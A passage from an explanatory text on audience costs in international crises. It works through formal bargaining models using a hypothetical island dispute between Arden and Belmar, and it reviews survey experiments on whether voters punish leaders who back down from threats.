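A visibly weak Belmar is nearly twice as likely to give way at the outset as one that looks equal to Arden. But if it contests the island, it is no more likely to back down later, because most of the presidents whom the military balance would deter have already given way. Even when Belmar looks stronger than Arden, it is more likely than Arden to back down once the crisis is under way. (The percentages in the bottom row differ slightly because the horizon comes about three days earlier.) This is what Fearon means when he concludes that observable capabilities and interests have no direct effect once a crisis begins.

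The observable balance of power and interests still has indirect effects, which Fearon (1994) traced in a simpler model in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. A challenger threatens, the defender can respond by mobilising, the challenger decides whether to go ahead, and the defender decides whether to fight. If everyone can see that the defender cares a great deal about the issue, only very determined challengers will make a threat, so the defender's counter-threat will probably fail. A defender with obvious military superiority mostly faces challenges over issues it may not care about, so a firm response gives the challenger new information and tends to work.

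Fearon tested these predictions on 58 crises since 1885 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. They held up fairly well, although one variable behaved unexpectedly. In a later article, *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002), he argued that researchers had long disagreed about how often deterrent threats succeed because they overlooked how states select themselves into crises. Anyone who counts crisis outcomes without allowing for this selection could conclude that caring about an issue makes a state's threats less credible.

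### Stubborn leaders

Özyurt keeps Fearon's rules but changes what the leaders are uncertain about. Both know what war would cost each side, but neither knows whether the other state is stubborn. A stubborn state never backs down, whatever the cost, perhaps because its leader is sure that colleagues at home would refuse to ratify a retreat. Each state is stubborn with probability *z*. Otherwise it is flexible, and may hold firm for a while in the hope of passing for stubborn.

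A flexible state stops quitting at lock-in, at time *w*/*c*<sub>i</sub>. But its opponent may become certain that it is stubborn before then, once all its flexible leaders would have quit. If none of them quits immediately, this happens when *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) reaches 1 − *z*, at time *v*(1 − *z*)/(*zc*<sub>j</sub>). The horizon is the earliest of these times for either state, since a flexible leader won't keep waiting for a rival who will never quit.

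In the earlier example, the island is worth 100, war costs 60, and audience costs rise by 4 a day for Arden and 2 for Belmar. Suppose *z* is 0.5, so 50 of every 100 possible leaders on each side are stubborn. Arden reaches lock-in on day 15, before anything else on the list, so the horizon is day 15. All 50 of Belmar's flexible leaders must have quit by then, but at the rate given by the formula only 37.5 would. The rest can't all quit on day 15, because Arden would then hold on for that day instead of quitting shortly before it, and Belmar's leaders would have had no reason to stay so long. The extra quitting must therefore happen at the start. If 20 quit at once, the remaining 80 shrink by a factor of 100/160 to 50 by day 15. Belmar therefore gives way immediately with probability 0.2, and the state with the more sensitive audience has the advantage, as in Fearon's model.

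If *z* is 0.8 instead, each side has only 20 flexible leaders. Belmar's all quit by day 6.25, more than a week before Arden reaches lock-in. Arden's would last until day 12.5 at their slower rate, but none has a reason to stay past day 6.25, when Arden becomes certain that Belmar is stubborn. For all 20 to be out by then, 10 must quit at the start, because gradual quitting reduces the other 90 leaders only by a factor of 100/112.5, to 80. Arden now gives way immediately with probability 0.1, and Belmar never gives way immediately.

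| | *z* = 0.5 | *z* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden reaches lock-in | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| Belmar's flexible leaders run out | Day 25 | Day 6.25 |
| Arden's flexible leaders run out | Day 50 | Day 12.5 |
| Horizon | Day 15 | Day 6.25 |
| Quits at once | Belmar, 20% | Arden, 10% |
| Average payoff to a flexible Arden | 20 | 0 |
| Average payoff to a flexible Belmar | 0 | 10 |

(The days on which flexible leaders run out assume that none quits at once.)

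### Why the advantage reverses

Arden's sensitive audience brings lock-in closer, which pressures Belmar to quit early. It also makes Belmar's flexible leaders quit faster throughout the crisis, so a Belmar that is still holding out looks stubborn sooner. When flexible leaders are common, it takes so long for them all to quit that Arden's lock-in comes first. When they are rare, Belmar convinces Arden that it is stubborn while Arden's audience cost is only 25, which a flexible prime minister would much rather accept than a war costing 60.

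The advantage passes from Arden to Belmar when *z* rises above *v*/(*v* + *w*), which is 0.625 here. Arden's audience cost doesn't appear in this threshold because it speeds up both processes in the same proportion. The threshold falls as war becomes more costly, and would be 0.1 if war cost each side 900 instead of 60. Nuclear powers in dispute over something minor would be in this position, which gives their leaders another reason to avoid the kind of public commitment that Reiter warns against.

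This reversal never happens in Fearon's model, because the number of leaders who never quit depends on the audience cost. A prime minister whose audience cost will reach 84 is willing to fight in more cases than a president whose cost will reach 42. Özyurt removes that link by giving both states the same *z*, which is questionable because voters who would punish a retreat might also make a cabinet more likely to refuse one. But the link would have to be fairly strong to restore Arden's advantage. If Belmar's *z* stays at 0.8, Arden's would have to exceed about 0.89.

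A high *z* also makes deadlocks more common. In Özyurt's model, stubborn leaders never quit and never attack, though he notes that letting them attack at some late date would change nothing else. If they did attack, two stubborn leaders would always end up at war, which would happen 25% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and 64% of the time when it is 0.8. When *z* is 0.5, there is a further 13% chance of war between a stubborn Belmar and a flexible Arden that has reached lock-in. No flexible leader starts a war when *z* is 0.8.

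### Choosing how firmly to speak

Leaders have some control over how fast their audience costs rise. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* (Özyurt 2016) adds an opening stage in which a leader chooses either a hawkish tone, which makes the cost of quitting rise quickly, or a dovish one. When only one leader has this choice and the two sides are otherwise alike, the hawkish tone is better if *z* is below the threshold and the dovish tone if it is above.

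Below the threshold, Arden gains nothing if its audience cost rises faster than necessary. If the cost rose by 10 a day instead of 4, lock-in would come on day 6, but Belmar would still quit at once with probability 0.2. Above the threshold, Arden does best when its cost rises as slowly as possible. With *z* at 0.8, Arden's average payoff would be 10 if its cost rose by 1 a day, half as fast as Belmar's, and 15 if it rose by 0.5 a day.

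The benefit of a hawkish tone comes entirely from the possibility of war. If neither side could attack, neither would ever be locked in, and a milder tone would always be better. In the example with *z* at 0.5, Belmar quits at once 20% of the time, but without the option to attack, Arden would instead quit at once 25% of the time.

Özyurt's 2014 article uses the model to explain why leaders make strong public commitments in some crises and avoid them in others. Britain gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falklands in 1982 but made only mild threats against Iran in the Abadan crisis of 1951, and President George H. W. Bush was explicit about Kuwait but vague about Bosnia. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because much the same pattern would appear if leaders spoke less when the interests at stake were modest, as Baum found presidents do, or if they had no intention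 of fighting.

### Does the cost keep rising?

Everything so far assumes that the cost of retreat rises steadily. Özyurt argues that a leader who holds firm gradually builds a reputation for resolve among voters and foreign governments, which helps her in elections and later disputes, and that she loses more of it by backing down late than early. This is plausible while she is still adding to her commitments, but *t* in the model measures escalation, and calendar time is only a rough proxy for that. If the ships sit at anchor for a month and newspapers stop covering the crisis, there is little reason to expect the audience cost to grow. Survey experiments have tested whether the public disapproves more of a leader who retreats after more serious steps, which is a different question from whether disapproval grows as time passes.

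Costs may also jump at the outset. Suppose both sides' costs rise by 2 a day, but Arden's broadcast immediately adds 20 to its own. Özyurt's 2014 article concludes that a higher starting level, unlike a faster rise, is always an advantage because it makes the other side more likely to give way at once. Belmar now does so with probability 0.33 when *z* is 0.5 and 0.03 when *z* is 0.8. But a flexible prime minister has also put 20 at risk. The payoff formula in Özyurt's later article accounts for this risk and gives her an average payoff of 20 when *z* is 0.5. When *z* is 0.8, her average payoff is −16, and she would have done better not to broadcast.

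If a prime minister can foresee a later jump in her audience cost, for example because an ultimatum is about to expire, she has to decide whether to back down before it happens. If the cost is about to rise from 20 to 50, she should hold on only if she thinks Belmar has at least a one in five chance of giving way as the deadline passes.

Audience costs could also level off. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) judge that the evidence that audience costs exist is stronger than the evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader to fight. Trager and Vavreck's estimates of how retreat affects a president's approval are more favourable to Fearon's argument. If Arden's audience cost stopped at 40, a prime minister with a war cost of 60 would never reach lock-in, and Belmar would face no deadline. However, in Sawada and colleagues' model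 of a defender trying to deter a challenger, lowering the ceiling on the defender's audience cost sometimes leaves the defender better off.

The argument weakens further if the cost fades. For a general cost function, Özyurt's quitting rate is the speed at which the other side's audience cost is growing, divided by the prize plus that cost. When the cost stops growing, the pressure to quit ends, and a leader no longer reveals anything by holding firm. When the cost is falling, a flexible leader has a reason to hold firm now and retreat later, once people have stopped paying attention. Lock-in may then be temporary. If Belmar expects Arden's voters to lose interest by day 40, it has a reason to wait past day 15, though it risks an attack while the prime minister still prefers war to retreat.

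Whether a state retreats also depends on what it expects to happen afterward. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco model repeated disputes between the same two countries. They point out that a state may accept a large audience cost if it expects lasting peace in return, but not if it expects its rival to start another dispute soon.

The horizon also depends on the assumption that waiting has no cost. Reich's *Dynamic Screening* adds a small running cost for things like mobilised troops, nervous markets and the leader's attention. The leaders most willing to fight then attack early because they don't think waiting is worth the cost. The least willing concede early for fear that the other side will attack first, so only the moderately resolved remain. In this model, a long standoff is therefore a sign of hesitation, whereas in Fearon's it is a sign of readiness to fight.

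In Reich's model, the crisis can also go on forever if both sides come to find retreat too costly and war too unattractive. Özyurt rules this out by assuming that a flexible leader would rather fight than let the dispute go on forever. This assumption is doubtful in a dispute over a small island, since many governments have had unresolved territorial claims for decades without going to war over them.

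## Why an audience would punish a leader for backing down

Fearon's and Özyurt's models simply assume that retreat carries an audience cost. Suppose Belmar's crews have landed, Arden's navy has stayed in port, and Arden votes in a month. Removing the prime minister won't bring the island back, and many voters may be glad their sailors are alive, so it isn't obvious why they would punish her.

Arden's leader may not even have made a mistake by bluffing. If Belmar gives way to half of all threats, a bluff over an island worth 100 gains Arden 50 on average, and a failed bluff leaves Arden no worse off than silence would have. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised this objection in 1999, noting that anyone who has played poker knows bluffing can be good play. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, notes that scholars have guessed at every possible reaction: some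 expect voters to disapprove of the retreat, some expect them not to care, and some expect them to reward a leader for at least trying.

Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that citizens have no reason to punish a leader who wants exactly what they want, even when her policy fails, because she did what they would have done with her information. They have a reason only if she wanted something different, or if the retreat reveals something about her that makes them prefer someone else.

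### Retreat as a sign of incompetence

Smith (1998) argues in *International Crises and Domestic Politics* that backing down reveals information about a leader's competence. A leader's ability affects how well a crisis turns out, but voters can't observe ability directly, so they judge it by results. Leaders who expect to do badly if they carry out a threat are the most tempted to break it. Voters therefore take a broken threat as evidence of incompetence and replace the leader, which benefits them in the next crisis, though not in the current one.

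Suppose half of Arden's possible prime ministers are competent, and that competent ones back down from 10% of their threats and incompetent ones from 30%. A prime minister who has just backed down then has a one in four chance of being competent, compared with one in two for an untried challenger. Voters who care only about future results should choose the challenger.

The conclusion depends on those percentages. A competent leader may be better at spotting when a bluff is likely to work, so may bluff more often. If competent leaders retreated from 30% of their threats and incompetent ones from 10%, voters should keep a prime minister who had just backed down. Slantchev similarly objects that standing firm and backing down can both result from the same sensible strategy, so voters can learn little about the strategy's quality from either.

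He also objects that Smith assumes the crucial inference, that voters would take backing down as proof of the lowest competence. On Slantchev's reading, the competent leaders in Smith's model make threats and carry them out if necessary, while the less competent make none. No one ever backs down, so voters never have a retreat to learn from, and Smith has to stipulate what they would conclude from one. Smith himself describes the result a little differently, saying that only the least competent leaders make false promises.

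This explanation holds up fairly well even if voters care about outcomes and not about consistency, because such voters still want a capable leader. But they have to learn something about the leader from the retreat that they wouldn't learn from the loss of the island. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that earlier survey experiments mixed disapproval of inconsistency with disapproval of leaders who seemed incompetent. Either kind of disapproval could produce an audience cost, so it doesn't matter to Belmar which one voters feel.

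### Credibility abroad

Voters might also punish a retreat because it makes foreign governments less likely to believe Arden's threats in its next dispute. Dismissing the prime minister would restore Arden's credibility if those governments distrusted only her. If they distrusted Arden itself, they would doubt her successor too, and dismissal could help only by warning later leaders that they would also lose office for bluffing.

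Slantchev's general point applies here too. Suppose the retreat damages Arden's credibility by 20, but a war would have left Arden 50 worse off than giving up the island. A prime minister who weighs these losses as her voters do will back down, as they would have in her place. They have grounds for complaint only if they value the country's credibility more than she does.

It isn't clear that audiences care very much about their country's reputation. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) notes that there is very little direct evidence that the public cares about reputation costs. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) reports research in which voters cared more about how competent a leader seemed than about how she managed the nation's reputation.

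### Honour and disappointment

Fearon justified his assumption partly by appealing to national honour. Citizens who feel humiliated by a retreat may punish the leader without expecting to gain anything from it. This resolves the puzzle about rationality, since people often act on anger, but it needs evidence that retreats actually anger citizens. Some evidence that voters punish in this way comes from outside foreign policy. In *A Model of Punitive Voting*, Lleonart Anguix cites experiments in which voters voted against politicians who broke promises, and in which they favoured honest candidates even when this left them worse off.

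A leader who shares the public's sense of honour will have taken it into account before retreating, so the public again has to care about honour more than she does if it is to punish her. Slantchev thinks this is rare, because the public in a crisis more often opposes escalation than wants it. A possible exception is a wave of anti-Japanese demonstrations in China, which the Chinese government could have used to show Japan that the Chinese public would not accept a compromise. Slantchev doubts that Japan should have believed this, because the government could hardly let the protests go on for long when the protesters might later turn on it.

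Another problem is that a leader can be humiliated without having made a threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, find plenty of evidence that the public cares about national honour but little that it cares separately about empty threats. If Belmar seizes the island while Arden's prime minister says nothing, nationalists may be just as furious. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, finds that a foreign leader's bellicose rhetoric makes a compromise look like an imposition, which pushes leaders at home towards war. An insulting speech by Belmar's president could therefore make a retreat more damaging for Arden's prime minister, but the added damage would not be an audience cost, because it could occur even if she had never made a threat.

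Acharya and Grillo's *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs* (2019) explains how the broadcast could matter even to voters who care only about the island. In the model, voters compare what they get with what they expected. Suppose they gave Arden a 10% chance of keeping an island worth 100 before the broadcast, and 60% afterwards. Losing the island now falls 60 short of their expectations instead of 10. The threat has made the same loss more disappointing, and so more dangerous for the prime minister at the polls.

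But voters' expectations in the model must match how crises tend to go. If Belmar nearly always resisted, a threat would barely raise voters' hopes, and the leader would lose little by backing down. Acharya and Grillo find that backing down after a challenge can even help a leader, depending on what voters expected.

### Punishment as a bargaining tool

Fearon also defended his assumption by suggesting that if citizens could write a leader's "wage contract", they would want it to penalise escalating and then backing down. They might gain from a leader who has strong reason not to retreat, as Schelling's house buyer gains from a bet he would lose by paying a higher price.

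An audience may well want to commit to punishing a leader who backs down, but by the time she has backed down, the penalty has already failed to prevent it. As Slantchev puts it, "Wishing a commitment does not make it credible." If it did, a prime minister could commit herself just as well by promising to resign after a retreat.

In *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) ask what such a contract should contain, leaving aside whether citizens would keep to it. In their model, applied to Arden and Belmar, the two states share some fishing grounds, and Arden's prime minister can leave the division as it is or start a crisis by demanding more. Only she knows Arden's chance of winning a war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If she starts a crisis, Belmar either proposes a new division or goes to war. If Belmar makes an offer,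 she can accept it or fight. The winner of a war takes all the fishing grounds.

Citizens care about Arden's share and about the harm war does. The prime minister also cares about staying in office, which in the model is worth as much to her as the entire grounds, and she may suffer less from a war than the average citizen. Citizens choose how likely she is to keep office if she leaves the division alone, if she settles, and if she fights. They can see which of these happened but not the terms of a settlement.

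The table applies Ashworth and Ramsay's formulas to a case where Arden starts with half the grounds and its prime minister bears half the war costs that a citizen does. Only the differences between the chances of keeping office matter, so the highest is set at 100%.

| | Cheap war | Costly war |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of war to each side, as a share of the grounds' value | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of keeping office if she leaves things alone | 100% | 100% |
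| Chance of keeping office if she settles | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of keeping office if she fights | 75% | 65% |
| She starts a crisis if her chance of winning a war is above | 60% | 60% |
| Share Belmar offers Arden | 70% | 90% |
| She rejects the offer if her chance of winning is above | 80% | Never rejects it |
| Overall chance of war | 20% | 0% |

### When citizens gain from punishing retreat

Under the best rule, a leader who starts a crisis and settles always has a worse chance of keeping office than one who never started it. Belmar offers 70% in the cheap war because it expects only prime ministers with good odds to start a crisis. Without a penalty, an offer that generous would also tempt those with poor odds, and Belmar would then offer less. The penalty removes the temptation because the 20 points a prime minister loses in her chance of staying in office cancel the 20 points of fishing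 grounds she gains.

Citizens who overlooked their influence on Belmar's offer would see no need for this penalty. Without it, prime ministers would start crises whenever their chance of winning was above 40%, Belmar would offer only the half that Arden already has, and the chance of war would be 40% instead of 20%. If the grounds are worth 100, the penalty raises the citizens' average payoff only slightly, from 58 to 60.

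Whether citizens should also treat a leader worse for settling than for fighting depends on how much harm war does. When war does little harm, citizens do best to accept some risk of it. The prime minister is then too willing to fight, because she bears only half the harm, and citizens correct for this by treating her better if she settles. When war does great harm, they do best to avoid it altogether and get the largest offer they can. Making settlement slightly worse for her than war strengthens her bargaining position, so Belmar has to offer 90%, enough to satisfy even a prime minister who is certain of victory.

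Punishing settlement more than war is also the better rule in more cases when the existing division favours the home state. For the cheap war in the table, this rule would be best only if Arden already held more than 80% of the grounds. Ashworth and Ramsay suggest that crises involving the United States since the Cold War might fit this pattern.

How citizens should treat a leader need not match their own views on war and peace. Ashworth and Ramsay call citizens dovish if, based on what they know beforehand, they would rather keep the existing division than start a crisis. The citizens in both columns are doves by this test, yet when war does heavy damage they should favor a leader who fights over one who settles. If Arden held only 40% of the grounds and war did little damage, its citizens would be hawks, but they should still favor the leader who settles. Voters who punish a leader for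 settling may therefore have opposed starting the crisis.

If citizens can see the terms of a settlement, they do better still by dismissing any prime minister who accepts too little. If war would do little damage, this would get Arden an offer of 80% and eliminate the risk of war. The prime minister would never accept less, so nobody would ever see the punishment. This is an extreme case of the selection problem, in which leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid the retreats that would let researchers observe it.

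The model has two gaps. In it, backing down means accepting an offer that, under the best rule, leaves Arden with more than it started with, whereas the prime minister whose navy stayed in port gained nothing. The model also assumes that citizens follow their rule. They lose nothing by following it because every leader in the model is equally able, but a real electorate might forgive a retreat if the opposition candidate looked likely to wreck the economy.

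### Observations that would separate the explanations

Snyder and Borghard argue that voters mostly judge the substance of a policy. Hawks resent a retreat because they wanted to fight, doves welcome it, and the broken threat itself has little effect on either group's opinion. The clearest evidence against this view would be a public that opposed using force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it. Snyder and Borghard looked for such a case in crises since 1945 and found no clear one. Even such a case would be ambiguous, because doves might be punishing the leader for having threatened force at all.

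These explanations can also be tested on a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) points out that voters who value consistency for its own sake should punish her too. Voters who punish out of wounded honour would have no reason to, since joining a fight isn't humiliating. Voters concerned with credibility abroad would punish her if they want foreigners to believe what Arden says, but not if they only want Arden to look tough.

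The explanations also differ in how much an excuse should matter. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Voters judging competence should forgive a retreat like this if the original threat was reasonable given the information available. Under Ashworth and Ramsay's rule, however, voters should ignore any excuse they can't check, because a leader could always invent one to escape the penalty.

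## What survey experiments show about public disapproval

Real crises provide little evidence about whether voters mind a broken threat, because of the selection problem. Political scientists have therefore surveyed voters about hypothetical crises. They randomly choose which respondents read about a retreat, so the caution of real leaders can't distort the result.

### The standard design

Most of these surveys follow Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), which described a crisis to a representative sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over its neighbour. Half then read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half read that the president threatened to use force but didn't. In both versions the attacker conquered its neighbour. Tomz then asked whether people approved of how the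 president had handled the situation. He also varied the attacker's strength, motives and political system, and whether the invasion would harm the United States, so that no single detail could determine the result.

Because the neighbour falls in both versions, the difference between the two groups excludes anger about its fate and measures an audience cost in the strict sense. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president, compared with 33% of those whose president stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a margin of error from 10 to 22. Tomz found it throughout the population and especially among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

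The results may depend on what an empty threat is compared with. Levy and colleagues note that these experiments generally treat staying out as a public statement that the country won't get involved. Arden's prime minister could instead have said nothing. If voters think better of a leader who announces she will stay out than of one who stays silent while a neighbour falls, the surveys overstate how much approval she would lose by threatening and retreating instead of keeping quiet.

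Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. According to Levy and colleagues, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another, and the figure was 61% after excluding those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, while a minority mentioned honesty for its own sake. People aren't always good at explaining their own reactions, so experiments that vary what the leader promised are better evidence about motives.

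### Does the penalty grow with escalation?

In other versions of Tomz's experiment, the president displayed force or made limited use of it before backing down. Tomz found that audience costs increased with the level of escalation.

This fits Fearon's model, in which audience costs rise as a crisis escalates. If Arden's voters reacted the same way, the prime minister would lose more by retreating after a clash at sea than after the broadcast alone.

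The comparison is harder to interpret once the president has used force, because the president who stayed out used none. If soldiers died, some of the extra disapproval may be anger about wasted lives, which people could feel even if the president had never promised anything. A fairer baseline would be a president who lost the same number of soldiers in a military action that came with no threat. Anger over wasted lives isn't a penalty for breaking one's word, but it can still push a leader towards lock-in because it makes quitting worse.

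### Separating the broken word from the threat

A voter in Tomz's survey could disapprove of the president for breaking the promise to fight, or for threatening a war over someone else's border in the first place. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the penalty for breaking the promise an inconsistency cost and the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost.

They separate the two by adding a third group, who read about a president who makes the threat and then carries it out. The audience cost then splits into two steps:

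(retreat − stay out) = (fight − stay out) + (retreat − fight)

The belligerence cost is how much lower average approval is for a president who fights than for one who stays out. The inconsistency cost is how much lower it is for a president who retreats than for one who fights. In Kertzer and Brutger's American sample, approval on a seven-point scale was 1.36 points lower for a president who retreated than for one who stayed out. Belligerence accounted for 0.56 points of this difference and inconsistency for 0.80.

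This matters to Belmar because only the inconsistency cost gives Arden's prime minister a reason to fight once she has made the threat. She can't undo the threat, so she will bear any belligerence cost whether she fights or retreats. That cost can still make her broadcast informative, since she wouldn't want to incur it over an island she didn't care about, but it works like a sunk cost and doesn't commit her to fighting.

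### The same experiment in seven democracies

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, ran a simplified version of Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in seven democracies in early 2023. Their comparison of the leader who retreated with the one who stayed out included 14,183 respondents. Retreat lowered approval in every country, by an average of 0.66 points on the seven-point scale. The figures below are differences in average approval, so a negative number is a penalty.

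| | Retreat compared with staying out (audience cost) | Fighting compared with staying out (belligerence) | Retreat compared with fighting (inconsistency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
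| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Original American survey | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

(The standard error for each country is about 0.08, so the gap between Germany and India is real but the one between Japan and the United States is not. The two parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

A drop of 0.66 is about a third of the standard deviation of people's answers, which is noticeable but less than half of what the original survey found. The Indian figure may be too low, because respondents in India failed the attention checks more often than those elsewhere, and people who don't take in the story can't react to it.

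The penalty for retreating instead of fighting was slightly larger in the 2023 American survey than in the original, so Americans had not become more forgiving of broken threats. But their view of intervention had changed. In the original survey they preferred a president who stayed out to one who threatened and fought, while in 2023 they preferred the one who fought. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues tentatively suggest that the war in Ukraine had made staying out of an invasion less popular. If so, a president who threatened and retreated had less approval to lose relative to one who never got involved.

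The size of an audience cost depends on what voters think of doing nothing, and that can change with the news. A measurement from one year may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### Hawks and doves

Attitudes to the use of force vary between individuals as well as between countries. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues scored each respondent's hawkishness from 1 to 5. Their pooled estimates imply that the most dovish respondents rated a leader who threatened and fought about 0.5 points below one who stayed out, while the most hawkish rated the leader who fought 0.9 points higher. Both groups preferred fighting to retreating, the most dovish by about 0.4 points and the most hawkish by about 1.35.

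Adding the two parts gives an audience cost of roughly 0.85 points for the most dovish respondents and 0.45 for the most hawkish, although a direct test found no strong evidence that the total varies with hawkishness. Hawks and doves therefore both lower their approval of a leader who retreats, but doves object mainly to the threat and hawks mainly to the failure to carry it out.

The doves' preference for fighting over retreating bears on Snyder and Borghard's claim that voters judge the policy and hardly care about the broken threat. Snyder and Borghard couldn't find a real crisis in which the public opposed using force and then punished its leader for not using it. The German and Israeli samples come close to that case. On average, both preferred staying out to fighting, but preferred fighting to backing down. Dislike of threats can't explain why they preferred fighting to backing down,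 because the leader who fought had made the same threat.

There are two possible objections to this conclusion. First, German doves might account for the average preference for staying out, and German hawks for the average preference for fighting over retreat. The estimates for the most dovish respondents count against this, although they rely on the assumption that attitudes change linearly with hawkishness. Second, the threat itself may have persuaded people that the conflict mattered to their country. They would then be punishing the leader for neglecting an important interest, as Snyder and Borghard would expect.

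The Nigerian results show why the inconsistency figures need caution too. Nigerians rated a leader who retreated 1.96 points below one who fought, the largest gap in any country surveyed. But they also rated a leader who stayed out 1.44 points below one who fought, so much of the 1.96 may be disappointment that their leader didn't send troops, which they would have felt without any broken promise. Their audience cost of 0.52, the gap between staying out and retreating, is a better measure of the threat's own effect because neither leader sends troops.

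### Leaders who promise peace and then fight

Levy and colleagues found another way to isolate the effect of inconsistency. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and told some of them about a president who said the country would stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. They call this "backing in", as opposed to backing out of a threat. The table gives the share who approved of the president.

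| | Sends no troops | Sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| Says the country will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatens to send troops | 29% | 53% |

A president who threatened to send troops and then backed out lost 22 points of approval compared with one who made no threat and sent no troops. A president who "backed in", by promising to stay out and then sending troops, lost 12 points compared with one who threatened to fight and did. Presidents who kept their word did about equally well whether they fought or not.

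Wounded honour can't explain why the public penalises leaders for backing in, which means entering a conflict after promising to stay out. A preference for leaders who do what they say explains the penalties for both backing in and backing out, but not why one is nearly twice the size of the other.

Part of the difference could be a belligerence cost. Suppose that breaking one's word lowers approval by *i* points, that threatening force lowers it by *b* points whatever happens next, and that these effects add up. The president who backs out has threatened force and broken a promise, and is compared with one who stays out and has done neither, so *i* + *b* = 22. The president who backs in has broken a promise without making a threat, and is compared with one who made a threat and kept it, so *i* − *b* = 12. Solving these equations gives *i* = 17 and *b* = 5.

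On these assumptions, the president who threatened and fought lost 5 points for the threat but still ended up 2 points ahead of the one who stayed out, so sending troops itself gained 7 points. Kertzer and Brutger's method would record only the 2 points, which would suggest that nobody minded the threat. The near-zero belligerence figures for Brazil and Japan could likewise reflect a dislike of threats offset by some enthusiasm for intervening.

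Levy and colleagues offer other explanations. People may take "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now", so that sending troops later isn't clearly a broken promise. They may also assume that a president who changes course towards war has learned something new. Respondents were 8 points more likely to assume this about the president who backed in than about the one who backed out.

The researchers also asked how each reversal had affected the country and people's opinion of the president. Backing out raised the share calling the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and backing in by only 8. Backing out also led many more people to say that America's reputation had suffered, while backing in had little effect. But either reversal added more than 30 points to the share who thought other countries would be less likely to believe American threats and promises. Respondents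 seem to have distinguished between a reputation for resolve, which only backing out damages, and a reputation for honesty, which either reversal can damage.

These answers don't establish which concern caused the disapproval. A respondent who already dislikes what the president did may choose every unfavourable answer, and Levy and colleagues advise caution. The large effect on perceived competence also supports the criticism in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* that experiments like these don't cleanly separate inconsistency from incompetence.

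### When the policy matters more

Audience costs can be tested on trade policy, in which many voters have a direct interest. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) examined how Americans react when a trade policy would break an international agreement. The violation mattered mainly to people without firm opinions on trade. People who strongly favoured or opposed trade barriers judged the policy itself and cared little whether it broke an agreement.

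Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, applied the audience cost design to tariffs. In their scenarios, a hypothetical president facing a trade deficit with another country does nothing, threatens tariffs and backs down, or threatens tariffs and imposes them. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down, apparently because they wanted to avoid higher prices.

A president in this position can lose approval by making an empty threat instead of no threat, yet still be better off politically backing down than carrying it out. The foreign government might take the threat seriously if it knew only that empty threats are unpopular, but it could ignore the threat if it also knew how American consumers felt.

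With military threats, by contrast, the surveys mostly found more support for fighting than for retreating. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, approval of a president who had made a threat was 24 points higher after fighting than after retreating, and the average respondent preferred fighting to retreating in all seven countries of the later replication. But Levy and colleagues didn't tell respondents how the fighting ended or how many people it killed, so they measured approval of a war that had just begun, which tends to overstate the war's eventual political benefit to a president.

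Trager and Vavreck partly addressed this problem by measuring approval at every outcome of a crisis, including a war the United States doesn't win. Approval was highest when the foreign state conceded. They also found that the president can control the size of the audience cost before any fighting begins. This supports an assumption behind Fearon's no-bluffing result, that determined leaders can choose stronger commitments. Since retreating from a strong enough commitment could lower approval more than an unsuccessful war would, their results are the most direct survey evidence that public statements could produce lock-in.

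The survey measured reactions to wars that respondents read about in a sentence or two. A real unsuccessful war would bring funerals and televised arguments about who was to blame, and would probably last longer than voters expected. A president might reasonably guess that approval would fall further than it did in the survey.

### Excuses

Arden's prime minister might justify backing down by saying that new intelligence has changed the situation and her admirals now advise against fighting. When the president in Levy and colleagues' experiment gave a similar explanation, approval after backing out rose from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the beginning.

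This treatment came from an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), where approval was 33% for a president who stayed out and 39% for one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. That difference was too small to rule out chance, so it is safer to conclude that a good excuse can cancel the penalty for backing down than that it raises approval.

Citing new information to justify backing down did more to repair the president's reputation for competence than the credibility of future American promises. Voters may forgive a leader who reacts sensibly to new facts but still expect foreigners to remember only that the United States didn't do what it said it would.

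The excuse was also unusually good, because respondents learned from the survey itself that the new information existed and that military experts agreed with the president. Arden's voters would hear about the intelligence from Arden, who would have an obvious motive to invent it, and a retired admiral might contradict her on the next programme. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately and found that either one reduced the penalty, with new intelligence working slightly better than expert agreement. Neither version included anyone who disputed the president's account.

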